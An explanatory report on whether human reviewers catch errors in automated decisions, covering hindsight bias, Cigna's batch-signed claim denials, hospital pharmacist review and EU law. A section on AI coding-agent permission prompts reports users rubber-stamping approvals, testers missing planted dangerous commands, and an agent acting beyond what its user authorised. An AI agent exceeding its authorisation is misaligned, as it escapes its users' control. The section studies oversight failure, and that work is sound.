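Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is the easiest remedy, but it has worked poorly. It made little difference to Fischhoff's students. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn some mock jurors about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events could have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning.

Asking people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers has not worked either, according to the earlier studies that Kamin and Rachlinski review. Some experiments reduced the bias by having people write down reasons why things might have turned out differently, but none eliminated it.

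Hiding the outcome should work better, because a reviewer can't be influenced by something she doesn't know. The gap between 24% and 57% in the flood experiment roughly indicates how much difference this could make, although the two groups also heard the evidence in different settings. Courts can hardly hide the outcome, since a trial takes place only because something went wrong. Some courts hold separate trials on fault and damages, which may make juries less likely to find fault, but jurors still know that there was an accident.

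A hospital can more easily hide outcomes from reviewers. An administrator can give them the file as it stood when the patient left, and software that records its inputs and results already produces such a file. But if the committee reviews only deaths, reviewers will know the outcome of every case.

The hospital therefore also needs to mix in cases that ended well. If it adds 176 randomly chosen survivors to the 44 deaths, only one file in five will be about a patient who died. About eight of the added files should contain an overlooked blood test, so the committee would also find bad decisions that did no harm. It would have to read five times as many files.

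Including cases that turned out well is unlikely to prevent the distortion if reviewers can see the outcomes. Baron and Hershey's students rated decisions with good and bad outcomes in the same session and still favoured those that turned out well. None of the four founding studies tested the combination of hidden outcomes and mixed cases in a working review system, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

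Recording what was known at the time protects against faulty memory. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A dated record would have corrected this error. It would do less about outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's students had the exact probabilities in front of them and still judged decisions partly by their outcomes.

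Some organisations try to direct reviewers' attention instead. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* advises hospitals to give reviewers specific questions about the care in each case. This advice is not a tested remedy, but reviewers can use the file to answer a question such as "Did the software use the latest blood test?" If they are told only to disregard a death, they have to work out how to do that themselves.

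Reviewers could also work in two steps. They would first rate the decision in writing, based on the file as it stood at the time. They would then learn the outcome and look for anything the file had left out. A death could still prompt them to investigate a missing test or an unreliable risk estimate, but it could not change their first rating.

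## How many errors do human approvers catch?

Approvers check a decision before its outcome is known, so they avoid hindsight bias but can't use a bad outcome as a clue that the decision was wrong. For the invented agency, prior approval did less harm than appeals only if approvers caught more than about 49% of the wrong decisions.

### What an approver needs in order to refuse

Suppose software proposes a fraud finding because a wage database shows earnings in a week when a woman received benefits, and an official must approve it. To catch an error, the official needs time to open the file, and the file must contain something the software didn't use, such as a payslip or the woman's own account. If it holds only the database entry and the software's conclusion, the two will agree, and more time won't help the official find an error.

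The official must also have the authority to refuse, and the EDPS says organisations too readily assume that officials have it. It gives the example of Ofqual, an exams regulator in the UK, which used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

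Formal authority to reject a recommendation does little good if using it puts the reviewer at risk. According to the EDPS, operators may let a recommendation stand because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves right. NaviHealth's staff reportedly risked discipline if patients' stays departed from the software's predictions. Under the consultants' plan, Michigan's examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a fraud finding.

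An official who has all of this may still defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. The EDPS thinks this is most likely when the software handles complex or specialised data and the operator feels unqualified to disagree with it. Automation bias can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. An official who only approves or rejects proposed fraud findings mainly risks the first error, since they never see the cases the software didn't flag.

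The EDPS regards a process as automated in effect if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, regardless of whether the law counts their involvement as meaningful. It advises organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

The EDPS also warns against assuming that software will flag the cases it can't handle. It recommends confidence scores, and says that a benefits system should alert an official when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. These measures would help with unclear cases but not necessarily with a faulty rule, because software that averages wages could give every wrong result a high confidence score.

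### Permission prompts in AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, such as changing a program and then running it. Some agents ask the user's permission before a step that could do damage. These prompts mostly protect files and computer systems and don't concern automated decisions about people, but they are a common form of prior approval, and developers can count users' answers.

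Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a programming agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Neither figure shows how many dangerous commands people catch, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. Each row of the table is consistent with a user who answers 10,000 prompts and refuses 300 of them.

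| Dangerous commands | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 290 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 299 | 10% |
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 30% |

A high approval rate limits how many errors an approver can catch. Someone who refuses 3% of decisions can catch at most 3 errors per 100 decisions. In the invented agency, where 5% of decisions are wrong, officials with that refusal rate would catch 60% of the errors if every refusal was right, and fewer otherwise.

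To measure the catch rate, researchers have to know which proposals are wrong. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

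Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Some of the decline over a session may also be due to which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a routine prompt, but weaker evidence of the share they miss at work.

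The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. A plan gives users a larger decision to consider, and they know what the task is meant to achieve. But this figure doesn't measure caught errors either, because users may reject a sound plan to ask for something different.

Many users also bypass prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of the agent's command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically.

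In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The company advised against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves. In the experiment with planted commands, though, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

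If the invented agency's officials caught only 13.6% of errors, prior approval would cause $156.2 million of harm a year, compared with $113.6 million under appeals. Officials who decide whether someone committed fraud may well take more care than paid testers, but an agency can't assume that they catch half the errors until it has tested them too.

### Correcting wrong advice and spoiling right advice

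Approvers can also do harm by refusing correct decisions. Suppose the invented agency's officials catch 60% of the 5,000 wrong decisions but refuse 4% of the 95,000 correct ones. They would prevent 3,000 errors and introduce 3,800.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them brought gains where people alone outperformed the AI alone, and losses where the AI did better. Approvers are therefore most useful on the kinds of cases they would have decided well without the software.

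*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined real bail cases in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

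The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology* on the effect of wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They reported that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

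The main evidence that human approvers do catch errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

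This is valuable evidence because the staff were making real decisions and nobody had planted the errors. It shows that they followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, but not that they caught most of the wrong ones.

The hotline staff also had an advantage over many approvers because they heard the caller and could look up the family's records, which let them judge the risk without the score. Hospital pharmacists, whose interception rates researchers have measured, can similarly compare an order with the patient's chart. By contrast, the Michigan investigators who relied on averaged wages were using the same faulty figures as the software. The fault in Allegheny County also affected how the software calculated some scores, rather than a rule that the staff applied.

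### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't listed, the software marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor signs the denial.

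Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This was prior approval, since the doctors signed before the claims were denied, but on this account they had neither the time nor the information to find an error.

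Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of those denials for a $350 blood test. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

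Quick signatures also made it profitable for Cigna to deny more claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna added the test. It would have lost money on these denials if a doctor had reviewed each claim properly at a cost of $200.

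Cigna rejects this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a statement that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple software for matching codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said that:

- the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures;
- it takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care;
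- most patients pay nothing extra when it leads to a denial, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them;
- the denials make up less than 1% of all the claims Cigna receives.

The last point is consistent with ProPublica's figures. At the reported rate, denials would total 1.8 million a year, which is under 1% of claims if Cigna handles more than 180 million a year. The quality of the check does not depend on whether PxDx counts as an algorithm, because fixed rules can also produce wrong decisions. The statement did not describe what a doctor examines before signing.

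### The lawsuit over the signatures

Cigna members sued in California in July 2023, and others joined the case later. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, even by the members' account, doctors were the ones using the software.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plans, but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the members had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments.

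At that stage the court had to take the members' allegations as true, so it did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had behaved this way. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal law.

Two named plaintiffs remain. One received a denial letter that named PxDx, but he said he learned only from ProPublica's article that Cigna was using it to review claims. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026), *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the parties' proposed schedule,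 written arguments on that request will end in March 2027.

### How many seconds an approver has

The most time an approver can spend on each decision, on average, is the available working time divided by the number of decisions. Cigna kept a monthly count of the claims each doctor handled through PxDx. The table shows this limit for three of the doctors in ProPublica's report, assuming each worked 40 eight-hour days over the two months.

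| Claims denied in two months | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Most time available per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 40 hours | 9.5 seconds |
| 80,000 | 27 hours | 14 seconds |
| 63,000 | 21 hours | 18 seconds |

At the average speed, the busiest doctor would have spent only 40 of 320 working hours on these denials. Even if the doctor had spent all 320 hours on them, each claim would have received less than ten seconds, which isn't enough time to read a medical record. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of 78 doctors for two months.

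Software can propose more decisions at almost no extra cost, but an organisation has to hire and train more people to check them. Suppose an agency has 20 officials, each with 1,600 hours a year for checking. If the software proposes 100,000 decisions a year, they can spend about 19 minutes on each. If the agency then connects a new database and the software proposes three times as many, they have just over six minutes for each, even though nobody decided that they should check less carefully.

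The increase can be much larger. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent as many letters in a week as the number of files staff had previously reviewed in a year. If the same staff had had to approve each case, they would have had about 70 seconds for every hour they previously spent on a file.

The volume of decisions affects an official's attention as well as the time available for each one. An official who approves 40 decisions a day, of which 1% are wrong, comes across an error about twice a week. The official therefore has good reason to expect the next decision to be right, and that expectation makes a wrong one easier to miss. Better software could make errors even easier to miss, because they would become rarer while the number of approvals stayed the same.

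### Approving the system instead of each decision

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that lawmakers have relied on an ability to oversee algorithms that people have not shown. Of the 41 laws, bills and official guidelines he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data-protection law does. Others require more of the person involved, such as Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

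Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it then makes things worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets the agency and its supplier shift blame to the employee who signed off.

The experiments on wrong advice mostly support Green's view of what people can do. The Allegheny County study suggests that catch rates depend heavily on what approvers know and whether they can refuse. That is compatible with Green's view, since he claims only that most of the evidence supports it. His claim about false reassurance is harder to test, but Cigna, at least, cited its doctors' involvement in court as proof that it had followed the rules.

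Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency would publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. He offers this as an alternative to both banning algorithms and letting them run unchecked.

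Approving a system before it is used is still prior approval, but it gives approvers far more time than approving each decision. With 2,000 hours, an agency could spend 72 seconds on each of 100,000 decisions or a full working year on the software that produces them. A year would be more than enough to compare a few hundred averaged wages with payslips, which would reveal the fault that MiDAS and Robodebt shared. Reviewing the software in advance would not catch later errors in individual cases, such as a clerk's typing mistake.

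Approval of a system also depends on what the agency discloses. The Australian officials who proposed Robodebt did not mention income averaging in their submission to the cabinet. Publishing such submissions would make an omission like this riskier, because welfare lawyers and former claimants could ask how the software calculated fortnightly earnings.

Agencies may also struggle to provide the evidence Green asks for, because they can't know how well officials will catch a new system's errors until officials have used it. They could run a trial with planted errors, as Anthropic did, before any decision takes effect. An agency seeking approval would also need to measure how often its officials are wrong without the software, since they are usually the alternative to it, and Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants.

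## How do hospital pharmacists approve medication orders, and when may they be bypassed?

In American hospitals, a pharmacist must normally approve a newly ordered drug before a nurse can give it to the patient. Hospitals have written rules for when staff may skip this step, and many now let software approve some orders instead.

The order itself is a doctor's decision. The decision to release the drug becomes automated only when software makes it without a pharmacist.

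### From the order to the dose

Suppose a doctor prescribes a blood thinner for a man with a clot in his leg. She enters the drug, the dose, how he should receive it and how often. The software checks the order against his record and may warn her, for example, that he already takes a drug that interacts with the blood thinner. She can change the order or dismiss the warning.

A pharmacist then reviews the order. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, which covers American and Finnish hospitals, the pharmacist considers the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines, and the dose, route, frequency and duration of the treatment. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, has also required pharmacists to check whether the drug is appropriate at all and whether the patient would be taking two drugs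 that do the same job (therapeutic duplication).

In this case, a blood test shows that the man's kidneys began to fail overnight. Since the kidneys clear this drug from the body, the usual dose would build up and could make him bleed. The pharmacist holds the order and calls the doctor, who lowers the dose. Once the pharmacist approves the new order, the nurse can take the drug from the ward's dispensing cabinet, which is locked and controlled by computer. The nurse checks the drug against the order before giving it.

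The pharmacist is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the nurse doesn't get the drug if no pharmacist looks at the order. Prior approval works well here because harms such as a bleed in the brain can be irreversible, and most orders can wait a short time. The pharmacist also knows more about drugs than many doctors do, and may have seen a blood result that arrived after the doctor wrote the order.

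A pharmacist's review of an order guards against only some medication errors. The Joint Commission's *Effectively Managing Medications* puts the reported rate in acute hospitals at about 6.5 errors per 100 admissions. Common errors include giving a drug to the wrong patient, which can happen after a pharmacist has approved a correct order.

Inspections also point to problems after approval. In figures to May 2025, Joint Commission inspectors most often faulted hospitals' medication management because drugs were not given as ordered (720 findings), according to the Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025). Another 223 findings were for dispensing drugs before settling questions about the order with the prescriber. These figures count only the faults inspectors noticed, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

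### The rule and its two exceptions

Hospitals can use Joint Commission accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, so its standards matter almost as much as law. Until the end of 2025, the Joint Commission required a pharmacist to review every order before anyone dispensed the drug or took it from ward stock or a cabinet, unless:

- a doctor or another licensed practitioner personally controls how the drug is ordered, prepared and given; or
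- a delay would harm the patient in an urgent situation, which includes a sudden change in the patient's condition.

An anaesthetist who chooses a drug, draws it up and injects it herself would fall under the first exception. A nurse who needs a drug for a patient whose heart has stopped would fall under the second.

On 1 January 2026, the Joint Commission deleted this rule as a separate requirement. Its list of changes gives only a general reason, that the rule was replaced by more direct requirements or moved to the guide that inspectors use. One new requirement is that hospitals prepare and administer drugs according to the law, the practitioner's orders and accepted standards of practice. In its 2025 briefing, the Joint Commission told hospitals that the key concepts "remain the same" and that those already complying would still comply. Hospitals therefore have little reason to think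 they can drop the review, even though the numbered standards no longer state it explicitly.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires hospitals to control and distribute drugs "in accordance with applicable standards of practice", which leaves the pharmacy profession to define much of the duty. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) published a minimum standard in 2013 that requires a pharmacist to review every order before the first dose, except in an emergency when the delay would significantly compromise treatment. That passage has no exception for a practitioner who handles the drug personally. It also requires hospitals to have a procedure for reviewing emergency orders afterwards.

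### What happens after a bypass

A dispensing cabinet normally releases a drug for a patient only after a pharmacist has approved the order. An override lets a nurse take the drug out without that approval, but the hospital still needs a reason that the rules allow. When cabinets were newer, a hospital asked whether having one removed the need for a pharmacist to approve the first dose. Relias Media's *Reader Question* answered that it did not.

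The amount of review afterwards depends on why the pharmacist was bypassed.

| Situation | Check before the dose | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy closed | Another qualified health professional reviews the order | A pharmacist reviews every order once one is available |
| Urgent need | No pharmacist review | The hospital should check that staff use the exception only for urgent cases |
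| Practitioner controls the drug | The practitioner's own judgement | None required, though the Joint Commission suggests random samples |
| Cabinet override | Depends on the reason for the override | The hospital decides which types to review and how often |

The rules are strictest when the pharmacy is closed, even though another professional has already looked at the order. But when a practitioner controls the drug, the order may not be reviewed at all. The Joint Commission's *Medication* guidance advises but does not require hospitals to sample these orders and check them for the problems a pharmacist would have looked for.

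Hospitals don't have to review every override. Suppose nurses override a cabinet 1,000 times a month, 20 of the doses are harmful mistakes, and a pharmacist reviews a random 5% of the overrides. She can expect to see one of the 20 mistakes. Her review does little for the patients, who have already had the dose, but it can still reveal misuse. If half of the overrides in her sample are for sleeping pills, nurses are probably using the override to avoid a wait.

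### The dispute over emergency departments

Emergency departments objected to the rule because many of their patients need drugs quickly. *Here's how JCAHO defines compliance* (2006), which uses an older name for the Joint Commission, reports that emergency medicine groups were already pressing for a change. According to *ED Accreditation Update*, they cited urgent patients, lack of time, disrupted work and too few staff.

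The Joint Commission accepted part of this argument. Robert Wise, one of its vice presidents, said in *Changes in requirement for ED medication order review* that emergency departments had told the commission that the reviews slowed their work, which could make care less safe. But he maintained that a pharmacist's review was important for all orders, and said many departments were treating any drug they used as urgent.

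Both sides could be right about the same order. A patient with a broken wrist may not be harmed by waiting ten minutes for a painkiller, so the order isn't urgent for that patient. But if every patient waits ten minutes, beds stay full longer and someone with a more serious condition waits outside. An exception that applies only when delay would harm "the patient" doesn't account for harm to the person waiting outside.

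In January 2007, as a compromise, the Joint Commission began allowing pharmacists to review emergency orders within 48 hours if they had not reviewed them beforehand. It suspended the arrangement within the year, partly because some hospitals didn't have enough pharmacists to review all their emergency orders even afterward, according to Relias Media's *What surveyors want to see for review of med orders*. Reviewing an order afterward spares the patient the wait, but the pharmacist still has to read it. A hospital saves staff time only by reviewing fewer orders or spending less time on each.

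Reviewing an order after the first dose also achieves less than reviewing it beforehand. A pharmacist who sees a dangerous dose the next morning can stop further doses and have someone monitor the patient, but can't prevent the first dose.

The Joint Commission eventually let emergency departments apply both exceptions broadly, to reduce treatment delays and what it called "patient backup". The doctor who ordered and "controls" a drug didn't have to stay at the bedside while a nurse gave it, but had to be available to intervene at once if the patient reacted badly. In 2007, Drug Topics had described this exception as applying to a practitioner who was "at bedside".

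When an order bypasses the pharmacist, a doctor's ability to respond replaces the pharmacist's check. This protects patients well against a sudden allergic reaction, which the nurse will see within minutes, but much less against a drug that slowly damages the kidneys, because the patient may have gone home by the time the damage shows.

### When software approves the order

With automatic verification, software approves an order that meets criteria set by the hospital, and the nurse can take the drug from the cabinet immediately. The share of American hospitals that reported using it rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023, according to *A 'catch-22' in hospital drug autoverification* in Becker's Hospital Review. Because these are shares of hospitals, one that automatically approves only saline flushes counts the same as one that approves nearly every order in its emergency department.

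The growth is in some tension with the accreditation rules. The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing* guidance, last updated in 2023, rejects automatically approving selected drugs across the board to reduce pharmacists' work. It allows hospitals to consider automatic verification where a practitioner controls the drug, as in an emergency department, on the grounds that the practitioner would be physically present. The exception therefore depends on the practitioner's presence with the patient, and a drug doesn't qualify just because it is low-risk.

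Federal inspectors who visited a hospital in Fresno, California, in autumn 2024 found that its software had approved about 60,000 orders in October, or roughly 2,000 a day. The hospital had introduced automatic verification in its emergency department in 2011 because it was worried about delays. The software approved an order if an emergency doctor had written it for an emergency patient, the cabinet stocked the drug, and the drug was not on a list headed "Never Auto verify".

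If a hospital lists only the drugs that software may not approve, the software can approve any drug the hospital overlooked. The Fresno list did not include intravenous fentanyl, a powerful opioid that can stop a patient's breathing, or propofol, a sedative. If the hospital had instead listed the drugs that software could approve, orders for any drug it overlooked would have gone to a pharmacist.

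The software also approved ongoing orders. One patient's order for intravenous fentanyl every two hours as needed stayed active for more than 21 hours. The same patient had an order for lidocaine patches, which the head of pharmacy agreed were not an emergency treatment. Urgency can justify giving a first dose without a pharmacist's review, but it is a poor reason to skip review of a dose the patient may receive ten hours later.

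The hospital had no written policy on automatic verification, and its medication safety coordinator didn't know who had introduced it. Managers decided to switch it off around the time the inspectors started asking about it. The inspectors described a potential for harm but did not report that an automatically approved drug had injured anyone. Injuries could have gone unnoticed, because nobody had reviewed the approved orders in the 13 years since automatic verification began.

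Restoring the full check would have taken 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six full-time staff, if a pharmacist spent one minute on each of the 60,000 orders. A useful audit would have taken one pharmacist about three days, reading a random sample of 299 orders at five minutes each. If 1% of the orders were wrong, a sample of that size would have had a 95% chance of including at least one wrong order.

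### What hospitals gain and lose by dropping the check

An ASHP working group heard evidence from the Mayo Clinic, another large hospital system, regulators and safety specialists. It concluded that automatic verification can bring patients their drugs sooner, make care more equitable and give pharmacists more time for complex and critical orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Patients with difficult orders benefit from the time saved only if the hospital does not respond by employing fewer pharmacists.

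The working group also described a "catch-22" in which regulators are reluctant to accept wider use without evidence that it is safe, and hospitals can't gather that evidence without wider use.

Hospitals can partly avoid this problem by running the software without giving it authority. The software would mark the orders it would have approved, while pharmacists continued to review every order without seeing the marks. The hospital could then count how many marked orders the pharmacists changed and assess how serious the problems were. If pharmacists reviewed 3,000 marked orders and found no serious errors, the hospital could be about 95% confident that they would find serious errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such orders.

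The trial would still not settle whether automatic verification is safe. Pharmacists miss errors too, so the software could pass a bad order without anyone noticing. A rate below 1 in 1,000 may also be too high for a busy hospital, since 1 in 1,000 would mean 60 serious errors a month at Fresno's volume. The trial would not measure the benefit of faster treatment either, because every patient would still wait for a pharmacist.

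The main loss from bypassing the pharmacist is probably in cases where the record is wrong or incomplete. If a nine-year-old girl weighs 80 pounds but her record says 80 kilograms, software that calculates the dose from the recorded weight will approve the order. A pharmacist who relies only on that number will approve it too, but one who notices her age will ask someone to weigh her again. The working group therefore recommended that hospitals make sure they collect reliable patient information, and that they develop standards for high-risk drugs such as opioids.

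### Sending pharmacists only the riskiest orders

Software can also choose which orders a pharmacist reviews. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*, a review of earlier research, describes a study by Jourdan and colleagues in which software picked out high-risk drugs and drugs with restricted uses. The researchers estimated that the pharmacists' reviews would have prevented 213 days of hospital care in six months, 73 of them in intensive care, and that every euro spent saved €5.09. These savings depend on their judgement of what would have happened to each patient without the review. The figures suggest that checking selected orders can be worthwhile, but they do not measure how many errors were among the orders the software left out.

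A machine-learning system could rank every order by its estimated risk so that pharmacists review only the riskier ones. Whether this catches more errors than reviewing every order depends on how accurately the system ranks orders and how pharmacists use the time saved.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 orders contain a serious error, and pharmacists who review every order catch 60% of the errors, or 120. If the hospital instead sends them only the 3,000 riskiest orders, which contain 160 of the errors, they can spend more than three times as long on each order.

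| Share of errors caught among the 3,000 orders | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 60%, as before | 96 |
| 75% | 120 |
| 90% | 144 |

If the extra time makes no difference, selection misses 24 more errors than reviewing everything did. Selection does better only if pharmacists now catch more than 75% of the errors in the orders they review. In general, selection catches more errors when g × c′ is greater than c, where g is the share of all errors that the software selects, c is the share that pharmacists caught when they reviewed everything, and c′ is the share they catch among the selected orders. A hospital that measures only how well its software ranks orders knows g, but it also needs c and c′ to tell whether selection is safer.

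Such a system can also make mistakes because of its training data. If it learns from orders that pharmacists changed in the past, it will treat an error that they routinely missed as a sign of a safe order. Once it is in use, pharmacists will no longer see the orders it ranks as safe, so they won't correct its mistakes in those orders, and it can't learn from them. Sending pharmacists a small random sample of these orders would help them catch some of the mistakes, but not the errors they routinely miss.

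Some hospitals use software to screen medication orders but still require a pharmacist's approval. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a Chinese system in which software returns doubtful orders to the doctor and a pharmacist separates the justified alerts from the false ones. Only orders that the pharmacist approves reach the nurses. A dispensing pharmacist checks the order again when the pharmacy prepares the drug, and can catch errors that the software missed. Pharmacists can also correct recurring errors by applying to change the software's rules when it overlooks a problem or raises alerts that don't suit daily work.

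### What carries over to benefits and insurance

Part of the pharmacist's advantage is access to information, which an agency could also give its officials. The pharmacist can open the patient's chart and call the doctor before releasing the drug, much as an official could check payslips and speak to the claimant before approving a fraud finding.

Other organizations could define exceptions the way hospitals do. An insurer might have to pay for an urgent operation before anyone has reviewed the request, but the urgency would not justify skipping the review of three months of later treatment. An agency with such an exception would need to check how often its staff used it, since emergency departments came to call almost any drug urgent.

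The exception for a practitioner who controls the drug is much harder to apply to automated decisions. It relies on someone who can see a bad reaction and treat it immediately. If software wrongly stops a woman's benefit, no official is with her when she misses her rent, and the agency may learn of the mistake only if she appeals.

Pharmacists also have less reason than many approvers to favour one answer, because they protect patients both by holding up dangerous orders and by releasing safe ones quickly. An insurer saves money when its doctor signs a denial, whether or not the denial is right, and giving the doctor more time and fuller records would not change that.

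## When does the law require a person before the decision, and when only on request afterwards?

Hospital standards require a pharmacist to review a medication order before the patient receives the dose. General laws on automated decisions are less strict. They tend either to require human review before the decision, with exceptions, or to let the decision take effect and give the affected person a right to request human review afterwards.

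| Rule | When a person comes in | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law, Article 22 | Before the decision, or afterwards on request if certain exceptions apply | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use, with the power to intervene | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Afterwards, on request, with a stricter rule for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
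| California's privacy regulations | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | In force, but existing users have until January 2027 to comply |
| US federal guidance on unemployment fraud | Before the finding | Active |

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if:

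- it is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. This later review is a safeguard for a decision that software was allowed to make alone. If someone takes a real part in the decision before it is made, the restriction does not apply. The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, explains this difference in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

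Public agencies usually rely on the remaining exception, a law that authorises the decision. Article 22 then leaves the safeguards to that law, which must protect the person's rights but need not include all the safeguards required for contracts. A borrower may therefore have a clearer GDPR right to human intervention than a benefit claimant, although the claimant can normally appeal through the ordinary process for public decisions.

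Germany's code of social procedure, for example, lets agencies issue fully automated decisions if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The agency must take into account any relevant facts the claimant supplies that the software would not have found. This rule helps a casual worker only if she knows that her payslips matter and sends them in.

### When a score is already the decision

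An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between one company that calculates a score and another that acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

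The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have covered SCHUFA, which calculated the score but did not refuse the loan, and the lender could not have explained to the applicant a calculation it had never seen. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although it is worded as a right.

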